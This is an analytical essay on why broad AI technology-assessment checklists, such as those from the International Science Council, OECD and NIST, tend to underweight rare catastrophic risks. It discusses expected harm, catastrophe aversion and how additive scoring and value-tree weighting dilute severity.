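# Why broad technology assessment checklists tend to underweight low-probability catastrophic AI risks

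## What it means to underweight an unlikely catastrophe

Governments and companies often assess an AI system's effects using a broad assessment framework, a document that sets out many kinds of impact, or many assessment tasks, to consider for any AI system. The simplest form is a checklist. These frameworks belong to technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's wider effects to inform public decisions. A common worry is that, because they cover so many ordinary outcomes, they give too little weight to very unlikely, very bad ones.

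Suppose a health ministry official has to advise on a new AI model for designing proteins. Her checklist has several dozen questions, including ones about patient privacy, the jobs of laboratory staff and the electricity supply. A question past the middle of the list is whether the model could help someone build a pathogen that kills millions. She thinks about it for a while, writes "unlikely", and moves on to the question about data formats.

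The official is invented, but her list resembles real ones. *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), from the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, includes questions about privacy, job losses, whether a system runs on renewable energy and whether it has military as well as civilian uses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and NIST, the US standards agency, have also published broad frameworks. The Council has a sensible reason for this breadth. It expects better decisions when assessors consider every domain, even if they can quickly dismiss some as irrelevant.

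Whether the official's list underweights the pathogen is harder to say than it looks. She may well be right that it is unlikely.

### Severity and expected harm

Severity is how much harm an event would do if it happened. Expected harm is the probability of the event multiplied by its severity, so a 10% chance of 50 deaths has an expected harm of 5 deaths. Most guidance on AI risk builds on probability and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but doesn't specify how to combine them. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for setting "risk budgets" for AI systems, does specify this by equating AI risk with the expected magnitude of harm.

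A tail risk is the risk of an unlikely outcome that is far more severe than the usual ones. The name comes from the thin end of a probability curve. The pathogen on the official's list is a tail risk, unlike a leak of patient data.

A harm or decision is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but a society can recover from many deaths, though not from extinction. A decision can be irreversible before any harm occurs. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies.

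A capability jump is a large gain in what AI systems can do between one assessment and the next. The official may be right that a catastrophe is unlikely with the model she is assessing, but that judgment may not hold for the version that replaces it in the autumn. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

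### Two hazards with the same expected harm

Take a steady hazard that kills 100 people every year without fail, and a rare hazard that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Their expected harm is identical:

- steady hazard: 1 × 100 = 100 deaths a year
- rare hazard: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

Over a century, the steady hazard kills 10,000 people. The rare hazard most likely kills no one, because the chance that it never occurs in those hundred years is 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%.

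This matters for how to manage them, even for someone who counts every death the same. A ministry can learn about the steady hazard by trying a remedy, counting the next year's deaths, and then trying something else. It can't learn about the rare hazard this way. If the experts misjudged it and the yearly chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times the original estimate. Yet the chance of fifty years without the catastrophe is still 95%, against 99.5% if the experts were right, so fifty such years would barely help the ministry tell which chance is correct.

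Compensation may also fail after a catastrophe. The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that a firm may lack the capital to pay for a very large accident, and that limited liability then weakens its reason to prevent one. In extreme cases, the accident might also destroy the courts and insurers that would have to deal with the damage.

Deaths that come together may also be worse than the same number spread out. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson gives the example of a remote village that has two doctors and would struggle to attract new ones. Under one option, exactly one doctor dies. Under the other, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but only the coin toss can leave the village without a doctor.

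The decision analyst Ralph Keeney turned this intuition into a definition in 1980. It represents a risk as a pair (*p*, *k*), a probability *p* of *k* deaths. As Stefánsson states the rule, (*p*, *k*) is more catastrophic than (*p*′, *k*′) if the expected deaths are equal (*pk* = *p*′*k*′) and the first risk involves more deaths (*k*′ < *k*), so the rare hazard is more catastrophic than the steady one. Someone who prefers the less catastrophic of two such risks is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the more catastrophic one is catastrophe accepting, and someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral.

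Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral because it multiplies expected deaths by a money value per statistical life. At the $8 million that Rheinberger and Treich report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, removing either hazard is worth $800 million a year. Some European safety regulators instead limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Such a rule is catastrophe averse if it requires an accident ten times as deadly to be more than ten times as rare.

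A simple formula shows how much this attitude matters. Let the badness of *d* deaths be *d*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ = 1 is neutral and γ above 1 is averse. The rare hazard then counts 10<sup>4(γ−1)</sup> times as much as the steady one, or about six times as much if γ = 1.2. If γ = 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road accidents, it counts less than a quarter as much. Nobody should apply an estimate from road accidents to a million deaths, but the spread shows that two assessors can agree on every fact about a hazard and still rank it very differently.

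In surveys, the public mostly does not favor catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies that put people in the position of a planner with lives at stake, and 13 of them point to catastrophe acceptance. In one study, 222 people considered accidents on the London Underground, and only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. This may be partly because people think it unfair to doom some in order to spare others, and partly because large numbers numb them. Most of these studies involved fewer than a thousand lives, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction. Rheinberger and Treich are unsure whether society should be catastrophe averse.

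This uncertainty suggests judging a checklist by a modest standard, which is whether it gives a rare hazard at least as much weight as the hazard's expected harm warrants. An assessor can apply this standard without showing that a million deaths at once are worse than a million deaths apart. Even so, it requires giving a lot of weight to unlikely hazards when the harm would be extreme. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once put the benefit of preventing human extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion, using a deliberately high value of $28 million per life and a population of 12 billion. On that figure, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be worth $33.6 trillion.

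### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

The 1 in 10,000 above is made up, and there is no agreed figure for AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (restated in Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some individual estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic at more than 10% within a decade and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Stefánsson similarly regards the experts' figures as guesses and doubts that it is prudent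 to base decisions on their exact values.

Some of the confusion over the word "low" comes from using different time spans. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a median chance of 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these are yearly chances of roughly 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 700. An official assessing one product for one year could fairly call either chance unlikely, but a government planning for the century could not say the same of 10%.

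### Three ways to underweight a risk

Saying that a checklist underweights catastrophe can mean different things, and each meaning needs its own benchmark. Intuition cannot serve as a benchmark because it errs in both directions. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that rich countries spend too much on preventing dreaded but improbable events. They also cite Jonathan Wiener's reply that people overrate hazards such as plane crashes but ignore the truly rare ones, which they have never seen.

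**The risk is missing from the list.** According to the *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026), risk assessment starts by identifying hazards and then analyses how likely and how severe they are. A hazard missed during identification never gets a score. If the official's list had no question on pathogens, her care in answering the rest would not help. Such omissions can be found by comparing the list with an independently compiled inventory of possible disasters, but no such inventory is complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating extreme harms from advanced AI, says the main limit of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot fill in the set of large-scale harms to which they might assign probabilities, and that they tend to infer future dangers from past ones. A comparison can therefore prove that a list omits a known catastrophe, but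 not that the list is complete.

**The risk is on the list but scored too low.** The official might give the pathogen 2 points out of 5 and the leak of patient data 4. To call the 2 too low, a critic needs estimates of probability and severity and a stated attitude to catastrophe, of which neutrality is the least contentious. The dispute over numbers weakens this complaint more than the others. A low score is plainly a mistake if the panel's 2% is roughly right, but if no figure is defensible, nobody can show by calculation that the score is wrong. That would not make the score right, since, as NIST notes of measurement in general, being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

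**The risk has a fair score that changes no decision.** The official may give the pathogen 5 out of 5, and the ministry may approve the model on the same day and terms as if the score were 1. The benchmark here is a rule, set beforehand, about what a given answer must lead to, such as a delay, extra tests or a refusal. Any such rule depends on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that an organisation or society is ready to bear. Without such a rule, a critic can still compare decisions. If projects with very different answers to the catastrophe question get the same treatment, the question has no effect. This test requires no probability estimate, so it is useful where experts disagree most.

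A checklist can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, adding a question about pathogens fixes an omission, but it has no effect if a ministry ignores the answer.

### Three possible causes

If a framework underweights catastrophe, the fault may lie with the institutions that write and use it, the list format, or the choice of content.

The argument for blaming institutions starts with incentives. Over a thirty-year career, an official who ignores the rare hazard described above has a 99.7% chance of retiring before anything happens. If it does happen, she may not be blamed. Participants in one of Rheinberger's studies thought a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as random acts. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that society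 usually protects lives better when it can predict fairly accurately how many will be lost. NIST concedes that its framework alone will not create the right incentives. If institutions are the main cause, the same checklist should produce different results in different organisations, and organisations that use no checklist should also neglect catastrophes.

The checklist format may itself contribute to the underweighting, because a list gives every item its own line, and often its own score, regardless of the size of the harm. If so, even a conscientious official's answer to a well-worded question about mass death should get too little weight when it is listed among dozens of others or added into a total. Changing the layout or the scoring rule should then change the outcome, even if the questions and staff stay the same.

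The simplest explanation is content. The people who write a checklist may leave out the right questions, perhaps because they start from earlier lists with other purposes. The International Science Council derived its framework from a report on digital wellbeing and the OECD's classification of AI systems, and describes both as narrower in intent. If content is the cause, better questions should be enough to fix the list. This explanation is also the easiest of the three to check, because the documents are public.

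## What the ISC, OECD and NIST frameworks ask about catastrophe

If checklists underweight catastrophe because they don't ask about it, such questions should be missing from these frameworks. But the frameworks have different purposes. The International Science Council (ISC) wrote a list of questions, the OECD wrote a scheme for describing AI systems, and NIST wrote a set of outcomes for organisations to achieve. Leaving out mass death is a bigger fault in a list of possible impacts than in a scheme for describing systems.

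### The International Science Council's questions

The International Science Council's guide began as a 2023 discussion paper, *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies*. The Council had considered a process for assessing technologies independently of governments, but decided it could contribute more by giving other assessors a framework, which it called an "overarching checklist" for governments and other institutions. Peter Gluckman, the Council's president, and Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser at New Zealand's defence ministry, drafted both the 2023 paper and the 2024 revision.

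The intended users include governments, regulators, trade negotiators, companies and civil society groups. The International Science Council suggests using the table when they draw up a national AI strategy, look ahead for risks or prepare the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. It doesn't specify what they should produce. The table has columns for the broad dimension, the criterion and the questions, but none for answers, scores or probabilities, so the health ministry official with the protein-design model would finish with a set of notes.

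She would also have no worked example to copy. Commenters on the 2023 paper suggested adding some, but the Council thought this would take a lot of work and might narrow how people saw the framework. It left case studies to policy-makers and experts in each jurisdiction.

The 2023 table contains 66 criteria and the 2024 table 74, each with at least one question. The Council added ten criteria in the revision, on matters such as Indigenous knowledge, energy sources and military uses, and dropped two, on equity and trade agreements. Twenty-seven of the 74 describe the system's data, model and tasks, including whether the data format is standardised and whether the model is open-source.

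None of the 74 mentions extinction, mass death or catastrophe, even though the Council says in the opening pages of both versions that some harmful consequences of AI "could be existential in magnitude". In the same pages, it says that enough credible experts have spoken up to justify a "relatively precautionary approach", and complains that claims for and against AI are often hyperbolic.

The question closest to extinction is whether large language models and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) could change the course of human evolution. It is listed next to mental health, among the criteria for the individual. An official could take it to include extinction, since extinction would end human evolution, but could just as easily think of slow genetic change over thousands of years and answer no. The 2023 wording was vaguer, mentioning only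 possible "changes in human evolution".

The table's only question about capability jumps is the second half of a criterion that starts with the system's computational limits: "Is it possible to predict capability jumps or scaling laws?" Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. The question covers whether a jump can be predicted, but not what it might make possible. If the official answers "no", which would often be the honest answer, the table has no follow-up question about when to reassess the system.

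The closest match for the pathogen on her list is one of the criteria the Council added in 2024, on whether a system has military as well as civilian applications. The answer is yes for almost any general-purpose model, whether it translates for soldiers or helps design a weapon, so a minister learns very little from it. The table also has a question on whether a disruption of the system would affect essential services or critical infrastructure. That question would identify a hospital network that depends on software likely to fail, but it would miss a model that helps someone build a pathogen, because the harm there comes from a system that is working.

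The International Science Council writes, "No single consideration included here should be treated as a priority", and adds in the same sentence that all of them should therefore be examined. The Council probably meant to stop users from skipping items, not to say that data formats matter as much as human rights. It says little else about the relative importance of the items, except that some will matter more than others in a given context. It suggests that governments could use the framework to define risk thresholds for their own use of AI, but proposes no thresholds itself.

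Ignorance probably doesn't explain the missing question. The Council's acknowledgements include Martin Rees, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director. They also include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and David Spiegelhalter, who specialises in the public understanding of risk. The Council consulted them but may not have followed their advice, and it doesn't report what any of them recommended.

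A more charitable explanation is that the Council wanted a general tool. It says that the framework also suits quantum technology and synthetic biology once someone revises the technical criteria, and that users will need to expand the table for their own context. The Council could reasonably leave users to add a question about pathogens if they need one. But a checklist is useful mainly because it reminds people of things they might not think of, and here users would have to think of the question themselves.

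### The OECD's description of AI systems

The OECD (2022) developed its framework with a group of more than 60 experts. Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic co-chaired the group. Here too, people who work on existential risk took part in some way, since the acknowledgements thank staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

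The OECD framework is for policy makers, regulators and legislators who need to characterise an AI system in a particular setting. Users produce a structured description of the system, which could go into a public register of algorithms or inform a later risk assessment. When the framework was published, the UK's medicines regulator and its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence were adapting it to help sort technologies for health technology assessment. The OECD left mitigation, compliance and corporate governance to related work.

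The description has 37 criteria in five dimensions:

- People & Planet has 6 criteria, on who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out, and what it may do to human rights, well-being and jobs.
- Economic Context has 6, on the industry, the business purpose, how widely the system is in use, how mature it is and whether essential services depend on it.
- Data & Input has 9, on where the data come from, who owns them, and their format, scale and quality.
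- AI Model has 11, on how developers built the model, whether it keeps learning and how transparent it is.
- Task & Output has 5, on what the system does, how autonomously it acts and whether methods exist for evaluating its output.

So 25 of the 37 concern data, model and task. For 13 of them, including the one on evaluation methods, the OECD warns that objective and consistent information may be hard to find.

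No criterion is about catastrophe, but a careful user could still include it. The OECD's sample checklist for the human rights criterion has rows for matters such as "liberty, safety and security" and free elections, and one for "aggregate society-level risk (please detail)", where our official could mention her pathogen. But the columns offer a choice between "outcome-dependent" and "no impact", so a model that might injure one patient and a model that might help kill millions would both get a tick under "outcome-dependent". In a note below the checklist, the OECD says that a risk assessment would usually also include likelihood, impact and mitigation measures.

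The OECD's criterion on essential services has the same gap as the Council's. It defines a critical function as one whose interruption would have serious consequences for health, safety, security, the economy or government, which directs attention to what happens when a system stops. The OECD also excludes AI systems used in military contexts, and so leaves out one of the more obvious routes to a very large disaster.

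The frameworks cover irreversibility only on a small scale. Under "optionality", the OECD distinguishes systems whose users cannot opt out of the output, can opt out, can challenge or correct it, or can reverse it afterwards. These categories work well for a bank's credit score, but they don't help assess a released pathogen or published model weights that nobody can recall. The closest item to a question about permanence is a row for the duration of an impact in a sample checklist on well-being.

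One OECD criterion on growing capabilities covers whether a model gains abilities from the data it encounters in use. This would identify such a system, but not a much stronger model that replaces it. The OECD recognises the wider problem, saying that a system's classification may change as the system grows in capacity or spreads, and that the framework may need regular review. The framework's description of a system also depends on the application, so its GPT-3 example covers only a creative-writing use of that early language model.

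The OECD framework comes closest to addressing severity in its closing chapter, on next steps, which lists three typical criteria for setting an AI application's risk level. Scale means how serious the harm is, with "and probability" added in brackets. Scope means how broadly the application reaches, such as how many people it affects. Optionality means how much choice people have about being affected. If scale meant severity alone, a pandemic would rate near the top on all three criteria, because it kills people, can reach everyone and gives nobody a way to opt out. Including probability could lower the rating, by an amount that depends on how one combines the criteria. The OECD left this for later work and planned to calibrate the criteria partly on a record of past incidents.

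The OECD never claimed to have made a risk assessment, so it would be unfair to fault it for not finishing one. The problem is that the Council later used the OECD's criteria, which were written for describing a system, as questions about impact. All 37 reappear in the Council's 2024 table, some reworded and two merged into one, and they account for 36 of its 74 criteria.

The International Science Council's borrowing from the OECD also shows in one small change. In 2023 the Council included a question on whether methods exist to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties". By 2024 it had removed the quoted phrase, leaving the OECD's exact wording. However, the Council itself added the question on predicting capability jumps.

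This is decent evidence for the content explanation, at least for the Council's guide, because a list assembled from older lists tends to cover the concerns those lists were written for. The explanation is incomplete, though. The Council also added dozens of criteria from other sources, and it could have added one on catastrophe, since the guide's opening pages gave it a reason to.

### NIST's early concern with unlikely catastrophes

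NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) says it should suit organisations of any size in any sector.

The main part of NIST's framework, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), groups outcomes under four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers understanding a system and its context, "measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do. A typical subcategory is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerances. An organisation that follows the framework ends up with policies, test results, records and decisions, rather than the answers to questions it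 would get from using the Council's table.

NIST says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not be taken in order. Users may apply all the subcategories or only some, whereas the Council tells its users to examine everything. But NIST's 72 subcategories are about as many as the Council's 74 criteria, and a busy compliance team could easily treat them as a checklist. NIST's framework is a broad assessment framework whether or not it is used that way.

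Of the three organisations, NIST wrote most directly about unlikely catastrophes, and did so at the very beginning, in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021), about a year before ChatGPT was released. On the first full page, NIST gives effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of what makes AI risks unusually hard to manage. It then says that work on potentially catastrophic scenarios should consider both the aggregate risk from effects that are unlikely but very harmful, and the alignment of AI systems as they become more powerful. Alignment roughly means making sure that such systems pursue the goals people intend.

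The word "aggregate" matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems are in use and that each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Every developer can truthfully call its own system's risk tiny, but the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5%. An assessor who looks at a single product would miss this combined risk, which a government might want to act on.

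NIST asked reviewers of the 2021 concept paper whether it had framed AI risks appropriately and what was missing. Over the next year it held workshops and took comments on the paper and two later drafts, then published version 1.0 in 2023. The concept paper's passage on aggregate risk and alignment isn't in version 1.0's executive summary, its chapter on framing risk or its Core. The executive summary does contain what looks like a trace of the passage, where NIST says that AI risks may be near or distant in time, likely or unlikely, confined to one place or spread through whole systems, and large or small in impact. The concept paper used the same four properties to warn about one kind of risk, but version 1.0 pairs each with its opposite and so says only that risks vary.

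The criteria for prioritising risks also changed, from "measured severity" in the concept paper to impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods" in the Core. Adding likelihood makes sense, because severity alone would put every imaginable disaster at the top. The resources and methods criterion is more worrying for tail risks, because a company with no good way to reduce a catastrophic risk could use it to justify ranking that risk lower, although NIST may only have meant that companies should be practical.

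One subcategory that replaced the aggregate view is narrower. It has organisations document residual risk, defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but only for end users and those who acquire the system downstream. This leaves out people who never use the system but could still die in a pandemic it helped to cause.

### The instruction to stop

Version 1.0 also added a statement, in the chapter on framing risk, about when to stop work on an AI system. NIST says that when a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its three examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

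This goes further than anything the Council or the OECD wrote. The clause on catastrophic risk applies even before harm is imminent. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company can't satisfy it by building a dangerous model and keeping it in-house. It also specifies in advance what follows from an answer. If our official followed it and concluded that the protein-design model posed a catastrophic risk, good answers on privacy and electricity would not make up for that.

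It is unclear how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". Read literally, the word covers any chance at all, and hardly anyone could then develop a powerful model. If that reading is too strict, there must be some probability below which the risk doesn't count. NIST gives no such figure, and says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Tolerance depends on the sector and the law, and may differ between organisations.

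Two companies could develop the same protein-design model and agree that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of leading to a pandemic. If one has chosen to tolerate a chance of at most 1 in a million, it would stop, while the other, which tolerates 1 in 10,000, would carry on. Both would be following NIST's advice, even though a pandemic would also affect people who aren't customers of the company that carried on.

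NIST's choice not to set a single probability threshold is defensible, because it was writing voluntary guidance for every kind of organisation, from hospitals to car makers, and one threshold would have suited few of them. It also expects organisations to follow any limits that laws or industry rules already set. But it concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has resolved how to specify risk tolerance. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI seems to be such a case, because experts' estimates of its probability differ so widely.

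The clause is also easy to miss because it appears in a background chapter and not in NIST's Core, which doesn't contain the word "catastrophic". A team working through the Core's 72 subcategories could decide to stop the project at several points. After the mapping work, it should know enough for an initial "go/no-go decision", and later it determines whether development or deployment should proceed. It also has to show that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. None of these steps singles out catastrophe. For high-priority risks in general, the Core's possible responses include mitigating, avoiding, transferring or accepting them.

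The Core offers less for harms that nobody can undo. It includes outcomes on deactivating systems that misbehave, retiring them safely, and responding to and recovering from previously unknown risks. These are sensible, but they work only if the organisation still controls the system and there is something left to recover. No subcategory distinguishes reversible harms from irreversible ones, or calls for extra care before a step that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

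NIST handles change over time better. In the Core, it expects organisations to keep mapping a system as its capabilities and risks evolve, to track unanticipated and emergent risks, and to consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques can't measure well. It also expects them to record any risks they will not or cannot measure. These outcomes give a team good reasons to revisit an old judgment after a jump in capability. They don't specify how large a jump should trigger a new assessment, and organisations decide for themselves how often to carry out periodic reviews.

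The Council and NIST frameworks therefore both acknowledge extreme outcomes in their introductory material, but neither lists them as a separate item in the part that users work through. An official who starts at the table of questions, as many busy people would, could complete either framework without reading about extreme outcomes.

### The generative AI profile and the pending revision

In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI. A profile is a companion document that applies NIST's general framework to a particular technology or use. This one names 12 risks, including easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That risk is the first item discussed here that clearly corresponds to the official's question about pathogens.

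However, NIST limited the profile to risks for which some empirical evidence already existed, and left out speculative risks that might arise from more advanced systems in the future. The profile therefore covers a pandemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help, but presumably not human loss of control over a far more capable model, although NIST itself had raised the alignment of advanced AI in 2021.

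NIST is revising the framework, for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, the notice above NIST's executive summary still described the update as in progress. The likely cuts include one of the Core's 19 categories, which is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

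NIST could cut the three topics without changing the instruction to stop, though it could also rewrite that passage in the same revision. The cuts alone would make the remaining items slightly more prominent, but they would not add the missing question about tail risks.

### What "super intelligence" means in recent NIST documents

A change in terminology could mislead anyone who searches NIST's recent publications for extreme risks. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

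AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Many scenarios in which AI causes human extinction involve such a system. The new official usage also covers ordinary AI products.

NIST's bulletins from November 2026 show the effect. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on "super intelligence (SI) incidents", which are cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The workshop took place in May, four months before the order. A week after announcing the report, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI report" on attacks against machine learning systems. Neither title means that NIST has started to assess machines more capable than people.

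The switch is also incomplete. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies still used the term "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) predates the order by nine years. Its title now uses the new term, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### The three frameworks side by side

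The table below covers the Council's 2024 guide, the OECD's 2022 framework and version 1.0 of NIST's framework, without the generative AI profile.

| | International Science Council | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | "Existential" consequences in the opening pages, but no mention of catastrophe in the 74 criteria | No criterion on catastrophe among the 37, but room to write in a society-level risk | "Catastrophic risks" in the chapter on framing risk, but not in the Core's 72 subcategories |
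| Irreversibility | Whether users can opt out of the system, or challenge or correct its output | Whether users can reverse an output, and how long effects on well-being last | Outcomes on shutdown, retirement and recovery, but none on irreversible harm |
| Capability jumps | One question on whether anyone can predict them | Whether a model gains abilities in use, with a new classification if the system grows | Continued mapping as capabilities evolve, and tracking of emergent risks |
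| Weighting | No consideration takes priority | None, with the combination of risk criteria left to later work | Priority by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods |
| Stop rules | None | None among the criteria | Development and deployment should cease where catastrophic risks are present, but each organisation sets its own tolerance |

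## How equal listing and added scores dilute severity

None of the three frameworks has a formula for combining its answers. An organisation that has to rank dozens of AI systems will probably want one, and the simplest is an additive score, a total made by summing the points for separate items:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

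Here *x* is the score on an item and *w* is the item's weight, or how much each of its points counts.

Suppose the health ministry turns its checklist into 60 items, scores each from 0 to 4 and gives them all a weight of 1, for a maximum of 240 points. A protein-design model that gets 4 on the pathogen question and 0 on everything else has 4 points, or 1.7% of the maximum. A clumsy appointment-booking system that gets 2 on twenty ordinary items has 40 points, or 16.7%. If the ministry sends its highest-scoring systems for closer review, it will review the booking system before the protein-design model.

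A broader list makes this worse. If the ministry adds another 60 items, the pathogen question can contribute at most 0.8% of the maximum score. A larger weight would help, but even on the original 60-item list, the pathogen question would need more weight than the other 59 items combined to push a system past half of the possible points alone. Few committees would agree to that.

Adding scores is reasonable in itself, since total expected harm is also a sum, but the points are out of proportion to the harm. Suppose the protein-design model poses the rare hazard described earlier, with an expected harm of 100 deaths a year, and each of the booking system's twenty problems has an expected harm equivalent to one death a year. The model is then five times as harmful as the booking system but gets a tenth of the points.

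### Topics with more questions gain weight

With equal weights, a topic's share of the total score depends on how many items the checklist includes about it. If a ministry gave equal weight to each of the International Science Council's 74 criteria, the 27 on data, model and task would account for 36% of the points, while a new question about pathogens would account for 1.3%.

Letting people choose the weights does not fully solve the problem, because the number of items influences their choices too. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the attributes in value trees, diagrams that divide broad objectives into narrower attributes. Each tree had the same three objectives but between three and six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of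 the tree, although in theory dividing an objective should not change its total weight. If safety deserves 40%, for example, then safety for patients and safety for staff should share that 40%.

This splitting effect appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute made it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

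Another explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a model on this conjecture to estimate and correct the error. If a flat list has one item for each of three topics, every topic starts with a third of the weight. Splitting one topic into four items raises its starting share to two thirds. Catastrophe could gain weight this way as easily as data quality, if someone wrote ten questions about it. But checklist writers can probably think of more questions about data, which they work with every day, than about an event that has never happened.

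The effect is less dependable for individuals than for groups. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, used data from earlier experiments to show that group averages don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights. If three committee members each give 90% of the weight to a different risk and 5% to each of the other two, the average is 33% for every risk, which is far from what any of them chose. A ministry that averages its experts' weights could therefore lose a strong minority view about catastrophe, even if nobody on the panel is biased.

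The splitting experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences* also suggests that people's answers reflect mainly the order in which they rank attributes, and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Suppose the official ranks the pathogen first of 60 items, and the ministry gives 60 points of weight to the first item, 59 to the second and so on down to 1. The pathogen then gets 60 of 1,830 points, or 3.3%. That is only about twice its share under equal weights, and its share would be the same whether she thought a pandemic slightly worse than the next item or a million times worse.

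### When a list exaggerates a rare event

A similar habit affects probabilities, but can have the opposite effect. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when analysts divide the possible outcomes into a set of events and have someone judge the probability of each, the judgments are systematically biased towards equal probabilities. They suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every event the same chance, and then adjust too little for what they know.

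A small change in a question's wording can shift people's probability estimates. Asking for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while asking for the chance that the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. Both questions have the same correct answer, but each wording pulled people's estimates towards the starting point it suggested. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication and extension of this work, supports the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

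*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. Suppose the official divides the outcomes of releasing the protein-design model into four: no serious harm, a data leak, a lawsuit and a pandemic. If the equal share of 25% gets 5% of the weight in her judgment, and the evidence points to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, she will put the chance at about 1.3%, which is more than a hundred times too high.

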